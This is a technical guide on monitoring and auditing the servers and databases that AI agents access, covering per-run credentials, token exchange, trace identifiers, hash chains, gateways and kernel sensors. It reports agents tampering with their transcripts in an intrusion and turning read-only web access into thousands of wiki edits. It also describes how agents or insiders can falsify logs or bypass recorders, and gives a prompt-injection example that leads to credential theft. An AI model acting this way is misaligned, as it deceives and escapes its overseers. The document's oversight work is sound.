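# Monitoring and auditing which servers and databases an AI system accesses

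## What an access trail is and what it has to show

An access trail is the joined set of records that shows which servers, databases and data an AI system reached, when, and under which identity. Operators need one because many AI systems now take actions as well as produce text. An *agent* is an AI model that runs in a loop, calls outside tools and acts on the results. It can look up a customer, send an email or make a payment. When someone later disputes one of those actions, or finds data where it should not be, the operator has to work out what the agent accessed and on whose authority. That information is usually spread across half a dozen places, several of which belong to other companies.

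### One refund, step by step

An online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests. A signed-in customer writes that order 4417 never arrived. Her message goes to the *agent runtime*, which many researchers call the harness. This software passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. The runtime combines her message with the shop's instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the *model server*, the machine that runs the AI model.

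The model server sends back a *tool call* to look up order 4417. A tool call is a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments. The model has no connection to the database, so the runtime reads the tool call, fetches a *credential* (a password or key that the database accepts) and runs the query. The database returns one row, with the customer's address, the price of €60 and a tracking number. The runtime passes the row to the model server, which returns a second tool call, for the parcel carrier's server. That server belongs to another company, so the request leaves the shop's network through an *egress gateway*, a server that all outbound traffic has to pass through. The carrier's reply lists the parcel as lost. A third tool call goes to the payment service, which refunds €60 to the customer's card.

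Each component can leave a record of its own part.

| Component | Record it leaves | What that record lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model server | Time of each request, model version, and the text in and out if the operator keeps it | Whether the runtime carried out the tool call |
| Agent runtime | Messages, tool calls and results | Whatever the runtime dropped, or whatever happened outside it |
| Credential store | Which program fetched which key, and when | What the program did with the key |
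| Orders database | Account, time and query; the rows returned only with extra logging | The customer behind the query, if all queries use one shared account |
| Egress gateway | Destination, time and volume of data | Usually the content, because the traffic is encrypted |
| Carrier's server | The request as it arrived, in the carrier's own log | The reason for the request |
| Payment service | Amount, card, time and reference number | The reason for the refund |

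These records describe different events, so they can differ without any of them being wrong. Suppose the shop requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above €50, and the runtime blocks the third tool call, a €60 refund, because no supervisor has approved it. The model server's log still contains the refund request, and only the payment service's records show whether any money was refunded.

### The questions a trail has to answer

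For the refund, a good trail lets someone who was not there answer the following:

- Which agent acted? The refund agent, in one particular run, with one particular version of the model.
- For whom? The customer who signed in, under the shop's refund policy.
- Which servers and databases did it reach? The orders database, the carrier's server and the payment service.
- What did it read or change? It read one order and one parcel status, and changed one payment.
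- When, and with what result? Each call has a time and an outcome, including calls that failed.
- Is the record complete, and has anyone altered it?

The question "for whom" is harder to answer for agents than for ordinary software. On a website, each database query is normally made for one signed-in user. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that with an agent, the person who made the request, the model that selected the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the call may all be separate. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They also say that reads, as well as writes, need authority and a record. Reading order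 4417 changes nothing in the database, but it puts the customer's address into the text that the runtime sends to the model server.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, reach a similar list by working back from the verdict an auditor wants to give to what the record must contain. Their list adds compliance and context. They observe that an auditor who checks a rule against a record can find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record does not allow a decision. If the shop's trail has no field for a supervisor's approval, the auditor cannot decide whether a refund above €50 complied, however many entries the shop keeps. The operator therefore has to choose the fields based on the rules, before the agent runs.

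Context means the steps around an action. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The trail contains both actions but omits an earlier email that a policy check blocked, the agent's rewrite, and a person's approval of the second version. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary email from a second attempt to get around the rule.

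Completeness is the hardest item on the list, because a missing entry leaves nothing to examine. If the trail has no entry for a second database query, either the agent didn't make one or the system failed to record it. Nian and colleagues concede that their measure of coverage cannot distinguish these cases. They suggest that systems write explicit markers at the start and end of each phase of a run, but they leave the measurement problem open.

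### Logs, transcripts and evidence

A *log* is any file in which a program records its work as it runs. Developers keep logs mainly to find faults, so it makes sense for them to shorten long outputs, keep one request in a hundred, or delete everything after two weeks. A *transcript* is the runtime's record of one agent run: the messages, the tool calls, the results, and the model's reasoning where the operator keeps it. An access trail joins logs and transcripts from every component so that an auditor can follow the refund from the customer's message to the payment. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to the model's own history, combining events from fine-tuning (further training for a particular use), deployment and monitoring in one ledger that developers and auditors can share.

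A log that works well for debugging can be poor evidence. *Auditable Agents* (Nian et al.) gives the example of a database call whose log entry omits the query's arguments and the returned data. The paper distinguishes coverage, the share of relevant actions that have a log entry, from fidelity, the share of required fields that an auditor can recover from each entry. Suppose the refund agent's log has an entry for each of its three calls, but each entry records only the target and time out of the six fields an auditor needs (agent, customer, target, arguments, result, time). Coverage is then 3/3 and fidelity is 2/6. The shop can show that its agent queried the orders database at 14:02, but not whose order it read.

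An access trail's value as evidence depends on who wrote it as well as how detailed it is. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines the runtime broadly, as all the code that executes between calls to the model, and identifies it as the place where audit evidence is produced or lost. In most agent systems, the runtime is the only source of that evidence. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the runtime. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a second company's model also found none among the same sixteen. They call a record that requires this trust hearsay, after the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct does not prove that conduct.

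Reading a record carefully does not make up for having no second account to check it against. Dai and colleagues copied 115 records, removed, rewrote or invented one item in each copy, and gave the originals and copies separately to readers. The AI model that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. A human panel, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The same readers were good at explaining what had gone wrong in a run, so a transcript can be very useful to a developer and still offer little protection against a false entry.

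### Four ways to spoil a record

Ordinary faults, such as a full disk, a fast clock, or a case the developers did not foresee, make many records incomplete or wrong. Dai and colleagues found such a fault in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, which they ran unmodified. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the runtime rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this fault or a related one, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model. Across all the frameworks they tested, 33 of 365 records that no one had altered would have misled a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent. Nothing inside the faulty records distinguished them from the sound ones.

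Outside attackers have a reason to delete the entries that show how they got in and what they took. They can also leave entries that are accurate but misleading. If an intruder steals the refund agent's database credential, the database records a valid account making a permitted query.

Insiders can often alter logs without breaking in. An administrator may have permission to edit log files as part of the job, and an operator facing a lawsuit may want to delete records. The best protection is a copy held by another party. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and each matched their own copy byte for byte. The shop's auditors can similarly check the refund agent against the carrier's and payment service's records, if the shop can obtain them.

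The agent itself is the newest member of this group. If it can run commands on the machine that stores its transcript, it can change the transcript. It might do so only to free disk space, or to mislead whoever reads the transcript, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do during the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Because of these cases, a plan of the system should first mark the *trust boundary*, the line between the components the agent could influence and those it could not. If the refund agent can write files in the runtime's container, the transcript there is inside the boundary. The database's own log is outside it, as long as the agent's credential gives no power over that log. The boundary moves whenever somebody grants the agent a new permission, so an operator who drew it last year may be relying on a record that the agent can now edit.

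Dai and colleagues tested how much recorders outside an agent's runtime add to the runtime's own record. They placed one on the traffic between the runtime and the model and another on the machine where the agent worked, both beyond the runtime's control, and compared their records with the runtime's. In the runs for which they had fixed every rule in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. They needed both recorders. In another test, they changed a runtime to report a failed software test as a success, both to the model and in its own record. The recorded model traffic then contained the same false result, and only the recorder on the machine exposed it, in all 11 runs where a test had failed. The experiments covered five runtimes and coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they provide little evidence about agents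 that work for days across many companies' systems.

### The reference monitor

People were asking what makes such a recorder trustworthy long before AI agents existed. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but feared that a user with a legitimate account would write programs to reach other people's files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the user may do. The study set three requirements for this mechanism.

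1. It must be tamper-proof. If a user can change the mechanism, its checks are worthless.
2. It must run on every access. Any program that may skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism, and has to meet the same requirements.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can establish that it works correctly in all cases.

Anderson illustrated the second and third requirements with GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. It suspended its memory checks whenever its supervisor program acted for a user. Together with its supporting software, it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Anderson also rejected attack exercises as a substitute for verification. He argued that they can reveal flaws, but that the system's security remains unknown if the attackers fail to break in.

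He wrote these requirements for the mechanism that permits or refuses access, but they also apply to recording, because a component that sees every access can also record each one. In the shop, that component might be a small gateway between the runtime and everything the agent can reach. The gateway fails the first requirement if the agent can edit the gateway's files, and the second if the database also accepts direct connections from the runtime. If the runtime did its own recording and had hundreds of thousands of lines of code, it would fail the third.

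Such a gateway need not slow an agent much. Nian and colleagues describe a system, Aegis, that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a protected record before the tool runs. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond. This measurement covers only the calls that Aegis intercepts. It doesn't show whether an agent can reach the database by another route, which the operator has to settle in the design of the network.

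Anderson also said that his concept assumes, but does not supply, reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. The first matters directly for access trails because, if three agents share one database account, even a flawless recorder will attribute all their queries to that account.

### Hashes and signatures

A *hash* is a short fixed-length fingerprint of data. The widely used SHA-256 turns any input, from one word to a whole database, into 256 bits, usually displayed as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing €60 to €600 in a log entry gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor who has yesterday's hash of a log can recompute it today to check whether anything has changed. The hash must be kept where anyone who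 might alter the log can't change it, because someone who replaced both the entry and its hash would leave no mismatch. In a hash chain, each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it, so a change to one entry changes every later hash when the chain is recomputed.

A *digital signature* ties data to the holder of a secret key. The signer has two mathematically related keys, and keeps one private while publishing the other. Software combines the private key with the data to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data. If the payment service signs its receipt for €60, the shop cannot change the amount without invalidating the signature, and the payment service cannot plausibly deny having issued the receipt. Surapani and colleagues stress that a signature proves only that someone with the private key signed these exact bytes,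 not that a person understood and intended the action. The customer's approval of "sort out my missing order" may carry a valid signature even when it leads to a payment she never had in mind. A signature on the refund agent's transcript also gives no protection against the agent if the agent can use the signing key.

Both tools protect a record only after it is written, so they can't detect one that was false from the start. Dai and colleagues showed this by adding a hash chain to a coding agent's runtime and making the runtime falsify records as it wrote them. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in another 14, and the hash chain passed verification in all 28.

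## Recording which agent acted, for whom, and what it requested

Suppose the shop has forty agent runs in progress, and all of them log in to the orders database as `shop_app`. At 14:02 that account reads order 4417, and over the next minute it reads 900 others. A month later, somebody finds the addresses from those 900 orders for sale. The database log is accurate, but it records only the shared account, so an investigator can't tell from it which run read the orders. She can compare the times and queries with the runtime's transcripts, but two runs may send the same query in the same second, and the transcript she needs may be missing. One of OpenAI's incidents in 2026 also involved a shared credential for a package server.

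People often give an agent their own password or key. *Back to the Future*, an article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this a common pattern and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability. Developers do something similar when they run a coding agent on a laptop under their own account. The laptop's security software then can't distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's, according to *13 million tool calls*, an account by the search and security software company Elastic of how it monitors its own coding agents. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

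### A credential for each run

The operator can start by issuing a separate credential for each run that expires after a few minutes. When the customer's message arrives, the runtime starts run `r-7f3a` and requests a database login from the credential store. The store creates the login `tmp-5521`, limits it to reading orders, sets it to expire at 14:17, and records which run received it. The database log then shows `tmp-5521` beside the query for order 4417, and the investigator looks up that login in the store's records to find the run. If the store deletes its records after a week, she can no longer match older logins to their runs.

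The store also has to verify that the program requesting a login is the refund agent's runtime. Operators can establish this with *workload identity*, which gives a running program its own identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) names one such framework, SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), and the software that implements it, SPIRE. A SPIRE component on each machine inspects details of the program requesting an identity, such as its user account and the container image it started from, and compares them with a list of registered programs. If they match, SPIRE issues a certificate, so nobody has to store a password in the program's configuration. The certificate lasts an hour by default and contains a name made up of the organisation's domain and a path such as `/agents/refund`.

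A SPIFFE name usually belongs to a service, so forty runs of the refund agent could all share one name. The shop can register a name for each run, or keep one name for the runtime and put the run number in the credentials that the runtime obtains. Booth and colleagues leave open whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task.

A logged credential doesn't prove who used it. NIST notes that API keys and bearer tokens work for anyone who holds them, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. A protocol called DPoP also makes the client sign each request with a private key, so a copied token doesn't work without that key.

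### Naming the user and the agent in one token

The login `tmp-5521` identifies the run but not the customer. OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program act for a user at another service, can include both in one *token*, a short signed text that the service checks before granting access. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published this method, called token exchange, in 2020 as RFC 8693.

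The runtime sends two tokens to the shop's authorisation server, one from the customer's login and one that identifies the agent. The server checks both and returns a new token, which is valid only for the orders service. Its central fields might look like this:

```
{
  "sub": "customer-2093",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent/r-7f3a" },
  "aud": "orders-service",
  "scope": "orders:read"
}
```

The outer `sub` (subject) is the customer, and `act` (actor) identifies the agent using her authority. The other two fields limit where the token works and what it allows. RFC 8693 also permits impersonation, in which the new token has no `act` field. The orders service would then log the customer reading her own order, with no sign that an agent was involved.

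If the refund agent asks a second agent to deal with the parcel carrier, this *sub-agent* exchanges the token again for one whose `act` field identifies the sub-agent, with the refund agent nested inside. Under RFC 8693, a service bases its access decision only on the subject and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as history. An auditor can use that history to trace the delegation back to the customer.

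The nested fields can describe only a single line of delegation, but Surapani and colleagues observe that delegations among agents can also branch and merge. If one sub-agent queries the carrier about parcels for two customers at once, a token with one subject can't represent both of them, so the runtime has to send two requests or record the second customer elsewhere. Surapani and colleagues also expect authority to shrink at each step in a well-designed system, which an auditor can check by comparing the scopes of successive tokens.

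Token exchange helps only where the receiving service reads the token. An older database that accepts only account names and passwords never receives it, so a gateway in front of the database has to check the token and log the customer, the agent and the database account together. The payment service belongs to another company and may accept only the shop's own key. Its log would then show the shop as the requester, and the shop would have to record which customer the request was for.

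### Following a request through several agents

A *trace identifier* is a random number that the runtime creates when a request arrives and attaches to all the work that follows. Each step also has its own identifier and that of the step that started it. Trace Context, a web standard, defines a header for passing these numbers from one program to the next, even if different companies wrote the programs. The refund, with a sub-agent for the carrier, could produce these entries:

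| Trace | Step | Parent step | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| `5c1e` | `a1` | none | Refund agent handles the customer's message |
| `5c1e` | `b2` | `a1` | Look up order 4417 |
| `5c1e` | `c3` | `a1` | Start the delivery sub-agent |
| `5c1e` | `d4` | `c3` | Ask the carrier about the parcel |
| `5c1e` | `e5` | `a1` | Refund €60 |

An auditor who starts from the carrier query can follow the parent steps from `d4` to `c3` and `a1`, and then to the customer's message. But entries link only to their parents, so if the entry for `d4` disappears, nothing in the other four entries shows that it existed.

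*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that a parent agent's records also point to its sub-agents' sessions. Each session has its own strictly ordered sequence of records. When an agent splits its work, each parallel path gets a new session number, which the parent must include in its record of the delegation. If somebody deletes a sub-agent's whole session, the parent's record still points to it, so an auditor can ask what happened to it.

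Trace identifiers carry no proof that they are genuine. Any program that handles one can drop it, copy it or make up another, and the carrier's server may ignore it. They also don't show where data went. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers mostly on the security of tool-using agents, describes a scenario in which hidden instructions in a software issue lead a coding agent to read a developer's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. The logs contain only ordinary-looking tool calls, and nothing connects the credential read to the outgoing request. A trace identifier would show that both calls belonged to the same run, but not that the request contained the credentials. To track data between calls, Chen and colleagues propose labels that record the source of each call's inputs and which later step uses its output.

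### What NIST has asked and not yet answered

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example security systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. In its February 2026 proposal for a project on agent identity, Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, and how an operator can tie each action to a person's authorisation so that nobody can credibly deny it later. The project's aims include linking user identities to agents, linking actions to the agents that took them, and tracking the sources of prompts and other data that an agent receives.

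The proposal covers agents inside a company but not external agents from untrusted sources. That exclusion would matter to the shop if the customer gave her password to her own shopping agent. NIST acknowledges that a business may struggle to tell such an agent from a person. The shop's audit trail would show that the customer requested a refund, even though her agent made the request.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a session description in Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In one response, two industry coalitions asked for durable logs that separate what a person intended from what the agent did, according to Kotz's summary in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".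 It offers a summary of the comments and still lists the project as soliciting more. Until the NCCoE publishes its planned guide, operators have to assemble a design from the existing standards.

### The record of one tool call

The table below records the refund agent's third tool call, the €60 refund, in a case where a supervisor has approved it. Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by its chain of people and agents, operation, target, arguments, permitted scope, time and session, and supporting evidence. The table's fields follow that list and add what an auditor needs to check the record itself.

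| Field | Entry for the refund | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | `rec-0412` | Lets other records refer to this one |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 14:06:31.204 UTC | Matches the call with the payment service's log |
| Trace, step, parent | `5c1e`, `e5`, `a1` | Connects the call to the customer's message |
| Agent, version, run | `refund-agent`, 3.2, `r-7f3a` | Identifies the agent that acted |
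| Model | Name and exact version | Shows whether a model update came before a change in behaviour |
| On behalf of | `customer-2093` | Identifies the person whose authority the agent used |
| Credential | Token `t-90c4`, for refunds on order 4417, expires 14:17 | Shows what the agent had permission to do |
| Tool and server | `create_refund`, payment service | Identifies the target |
| Arguments | Order 4417, €60, original card | Shows what the agent requested |
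| Policy decision | Rule `refunds-12` requires approval above €50; `supervisor-14` approved at 14:06:29 | Lets the auditor check compliance |
| Phase | Before execution | Shows whether the check came before the payment |
| Outcome | Allowed | Shows what the policy check decided |
| Recorder | Tool gateway | Shows who wrote the record |
| Previous record's hash | `9b1f…` | Helps reveal later changes |

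After the payment service replies, the gateway writes another record with the result, the payment reference, the time taken and the number `rec-0412`. Sharif requires such a pair of records for any action that changes data or moves money in a system that EU law classes as high-risk. If the gateway crashes during the payment, the earlier record survives, and the shop knows to ask the payment service what happened. If the gateway wrote a record only afterwards, a crash could leave a €60 payment unrecorded. The gateway itself supplies the "before execution" label, but an auditor can check it against the payment service's timestamp.

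The policy field can contain an approval given with little thought. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" by reflex, which undermines the accountability that approval was meant to provide. The shop could also record what the supervisor saw and when the request reached her screen. If she approved it half a second later, an auditor could infer that she probably didn't review it carefully.

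### Three schemas compared

Developers can choose from several existing formats, which vary widely in how established they are. Chen and colleagues include a sample record for one tool call in an appendix, but describe it as an illustration that nobody has validated in production.

Sharif's format is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. Internet-Drafts expire after at most six months unless replaced, and the IETF states in its standard notice that they should be cited only as work in progress. This one is an individual draft that no IETF working group has adopted, and the "Standards Track" label on its first page shows only the status its author intends for it. The version of 19 August 2026 expires on 19 February 2027. The draft maps its fields to the EU AI Act's logging duty, but it is still a proposal by one author at one security firm, and its scale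 of trust levels comes from another of his drafts.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names for monitoring data, so that different products can read the same records. Many monitoring tools can already read OpenTelemetry data. The project's conventions for generative AI include names for the agent, the model, the tool and the tool call. The 2025 versions still marked these conventions as under development, so the names could change.

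| | Chen and colleagues | Sharif | OpenTelemetry (2025 versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person behind the request | User number | No dedicated field | None in the generative AI set |
| Links between steps | Session, plan step and call numbers | Session number and previous record | Trace, step and parent step |
| Arguments | Readable text and a hash | Hash only | Readable text, off by default |
| Policy decision | Rule, version and decision | Outcome, with optional rule and reasons for refusal | No dedicated field |
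| Protection against changes | None in the sample | Hash chain, optional signature | None |

None of the twelve mandatory fields in Sharif's format identifies the customer. An optional field records a person who overrides the agent, but not the original request. The shop could add the customer's number as an extra field, which the format allows, although another company's software might not be able to interpret it.

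OpenTelemetry is probably the easiest starting point for a shop that already uses it to monitor other software, because it links the steps together. The shop would have to add the customer and the policy decision to the record. It would also have to turn off *sampling*, which keeps only some traces and would probably discard the record of the disputed refund.

### Storing the content or its hash

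Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit record. The recorder stores a hash of the tool's arguments, and any readable copy goes into a separate system with its own access controls, linked by the record number. This keeps customers' addresses out of a log that many people may read. Chen and colleagues also recommend hashes for privacy, although their sample record contains a readable file path next to its hash.

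An auditor can use a hash to check a copy of the arguments, but only if someone kept the copy. The auditor can't tell from the hash of an order lookup alone whose order the agent read. The copy also has to match the original exactly, because "60" and "60.00" give different hashes. Sharif therefore requires a fixed way of writing out each record before hashing it.

Hashing also gives little protection to short values such as a four-digit order number. Anyone who knows the format of the arguments can hash all 10,000 possible numbers on a laptop in less than a second and see which one matches. Sharif's claim that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original content is therefore true for a long document but not for an order number, and he accepts elsewhere in the draft that hashed records can still contain personal data. The shop can prevent this guessing by mixing a secret key into the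 hash, as long as it keeps the key away from people who can read the log.

Saving storage space is a weak reason to discard the arguments. Sharif estimates 10 to 20 MB a day for an agent that produces 10,000 records, or at most about 7 GB a year. Short arguments such as an order number and an amount would add little to that. Full results can be far larger and more sensitive, especially when an agent reads whole files.

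For the refund agent, it makes sense to store the arguments in readable form under restricted access and keep the full results separately for a shorter time. A stricter rule might suit a hospital, where the arguments alone could reveal a diagnosis. In either case, the operator should remove passwords and tokens before writing the record, because a log containing working credentials is a target for attackers.

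### Elastic's thirteen million events

Elastic gave hundreds of its developers the coding agent Cursor, then realised it had no record of what the agent did. Cursor can run commands, edit files and call outside tools on a developer's laptop. It also has *hooks*, points at which it starts another program and passes it a description of what is happening. Elastic registered a script of about 280 lines to run on thirteen kinds of event, including the start of a session, a shell command, a file read and the start of a sub-agent.

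When an agent is about to run a command, Cursor sends the details to a script and waits for permission. The script first replies "allow", then writes one line to a file on the laptop. Software that Elastic already had on its machines sends the file to a central database. Each line contains the time, user, machine, model, session and kind of event, and any command, file path or tool server involved. These lines show that a command came from an agent, which the laptop's ordinary security records could not show.

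In the first two months after a rollout in May 2026, Elastic collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. The number of actions must be smaller, because a single command can trigger one hook before it runs and others afterwards.

Elastic's security team can now look up which machines ran an agent that read a private key file last week, or list every command that agents ran on one laptop. The team can also count the outside tool servers that agents use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Previously, it relied on people remembering to mention these servers. It found more than 300, and 86% of them had only one or two users. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, which surprised the team. Elastic's query language returns at most 1,000 rows unless the user raises the limit, so an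 investigator could mistake a shortened list for a complete one.

The first version of the log stored the user's identity and the original event data, whose structure varied between hooks. It held all the information but was very hard to search. Elastic then copied the command, file path, tool name and server into fixed fields and kept the original data as a fallback.

Some machines also produced no records even though the deployment tools reported success. Cursor reads its hook settings only at startup, so the recorder didn't run until the developer restarted Cursor. A space in the script's file path also stopped the script from running, without any error message. Checking that the recorder is installed would not reveal either fault, so operators should also run a known command on each machine and look for its entry.

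Elastic chose not to collect file contents, prompts or model responses, and told staff so before the rollout. It reports no objections. Recorded commands can still contain a password or a customer's name. The fallback copy also includes new fields as soon as Cursor adds them, so Elastic would have to check after each update that none of them contains something it promised to leave out. Without prompts and responses, the records also can't show why an agent ran a command.

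### From a requested command to what it did

A tool-call record contains the request, which may be only a small part of what happened. Elastic's published sample shows the command `npm test`, which runs a software project's tests. Those tests might only check some arithmetic, or they might query a database and contact a dozen outside servers. The hook would record the same command either way, because the connections come from programs that the command starts.

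The agent may also be able to change the record. Elastic acknowledges that a developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks, and that the log file's owner can change it before it leaves the laptop. The agent runs under the developer's account, so it can generally write to that file too. Elastic can detect when a machine stays active but stops sending events, though it would have a harder time detecting a change to a single line.

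A gateway outside the runtime would keep the record out of the agent's reach, but if the agent started a program that connected directly to the database, the gateway would not record that connection.

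## Recording connections on the network and the host

A program that bypasses the gateway still has to open the connection through its machine's operating system and send traffic over the network. Both steps can leave records that do not depend on the agent runtime, whose transcript the agent may be able to edit.

### The carrier lookup in seven logs

Suppose the refund agent passes the parcel question to its delivery sub-agent, which runs in its own container, isolated from other software on the same machine. The sub-agent's program sends the carrier's domain name to a *DNS server* (Domain Name System), which returns an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on a network. The program then uses the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, to open a connection to that address. The connection is encrypted with TLS, the encryption used by secure websites, and passes through the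 shop's egress gateway.

| Log | Entry |
|---|---|
| DNS server | 14:04:10.10: `10.0.3.17` asked for `api.carrier.example`; answer `203.0.113.40` |
| Connection flows | 14:04:10.12: `10.0.3.17` to `203.0.113.40`, port 443, 0.3 seconds, 1,900 bytes out, 4,600 bytes in |
| Gateway without decryption | 14:04:10.12: `10.0.3.17` to server name `api.carrier.example`, allowed |
| Gateway with decryption | The same, plus the parcel number, trace `5c1e`, step `d4`, and the reply "lost" |
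| Kernel sensor | 14:04:10.11: process 8812, program `python3`, container `delivery-r-7f3a`, connected to `203.0.113.40` |
| Container cluster | 14:04:08.40: account `refund-runtime` created container `delivery-r-7f3a` |
| Cloud control plane | 14:04:09.20: role `delivery-agent` read the secret `carrier-api-key` |

Only the decrypting gateway's entry contains the trace identifier. An auditor has to match the other entries by time, address and container name, so the machines' clocks have to be synchronized. Clusters also reuse addresses, so ten minutes later `10.0.3.17` may belong to a different container. The shop needs the cluster's records to find out which container had that address at 14:04.

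### What the network logs miss

The DNS log shows that something at `10.0.3.17` looked up the carrier's address, but not whether it then connected. A program leaves no entry if it reuses an earlier answer, has the address written into its code, or uses another DNS server. The operator can block access to other DNS servers. *Connection Escrow* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a system that does this from the kernel as part of controlling agents' outgoing connections.

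Flow records come from network equipment or the cloud provider, so they need no software on the agent's machine. If they cover the internal network, they also include direct connections to the orders database that bypass the egress gateway. However, they identify the other side only by its address. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on container clusters, notes that rules based on addresses are inadequate because the addresses of outside services change. To interpret old logs, the shop should keep the DNS answers for as long as it keeps the flow records, since `203.0.113.40` may belong to another company by next year.

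A gateway that doesn't decrypt traffic can usually still read the server name, because most programs send it unencrypted in their first TLS message. The program supplies that name, so the gateway should check that it matches the address. The gateway also can't see how many requests one connection carries. Gopalakrishna tested a connection with a harmless first request and a second one that sent data out. A check of the first message alone would have missed the second request.

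To read the requests, the gateway has to end the agent's encrypted connection and open a second one to the carrier. The shop must first configure the agent's machine to trust the gateway's certificate. The gateway can then log the parcel number and the trace identifier, but it also handles customers' data and access keys in readable form, which makes it a valuable target. Some programs accept only a specific certificate, so the operator has to exempt or block them.

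An accurate list of destinations can still be misleading if it leaves out the requests. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents began posting messages on a German-language programming wiki in May 2026, although OpenAI had meant their web access for reading only. The article cites Reuters' count of more than 15,000 edits. In a log of server names, those edits would look like visits to a programming site. A decrypting gateway could record whether each request fetched a page or submitted text, and how much text it sent. Some sites accept changes through an ordinary page request, so the type of request isn't always conclusive.

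### Sensors in the kernel

The kernel can identify which program on a machine opened a connection, because it opens the connection on the program's behalf. Network logs don't contain this information. On Linux, operators increasingly record connections with *eBPF*, which lets an administrator attach small programs to chosen points in the kernel. The kernel checks that each of these programs will finish and uses memory safely before loading it.

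*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines two sets of eBPF probes. One set copies the agent's exchanges with the model from inside the encryption library, where the text is still readable. The other reports when a program starts or opens a file or connection. AgentSight builds a tree of the processes that descend from the agent and discards events from unrelated ones. It then links each model reply to the actions that followed, using the tree, a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and matching details such as file names. A second language model checks the result for suspicious sequences. Cursor's hook records `npm test` as a single command, but a sensor like this could list every server that the tests contacted.

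Zheng and colleagues timed the coding agent Claude Code on three tasks, with three runs of each task with AgentSight and three without.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling the repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average overhead is 2.9%. A model's response time varies from run to run, so three runs give only a rough figure.

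*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) measured the extra processor time needed to record connections alone. In a test of 50,000 web connections to a server, recording each connection increased processor time by between 0.8% and 1.7%, depending on the type of eBPF program.

Complete monitoring tools did worse in their tests. Four research tools that assemble events into a graph lost 90 to 100% of events in most tests. A fifth, eAudit, writes a plain stream of events and lost none, with 5.9% overhead on the network test. Operators comparing tools should therefore check event loss as well as overhead. Houssel and colleagues also warn that a sensor that reads the destination address when the program makes a request can record the wrong one, because the program may change it before the kernel acts. Sensors attached to the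 kernel's later security checks resist this, because the kernel has already made its own copy of the address.

The sensor also has to cover the right processes. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes the problem of monitoring only one process when an agent may start sub-agents and tools in other containers. Gopalakrishna instead attaches the sensor to the container, so it covers every process inside. For each connection, the record contains the kernel's connection number, the process, a hash of the program file, the container and its SPIFFE name. The kernel and a trusted component on the machine supply these fields, so the agent can't disguise a program by renaming it. In one test, a program that opened its own connection evaded an ordinary proxy but not the kernel sensor.

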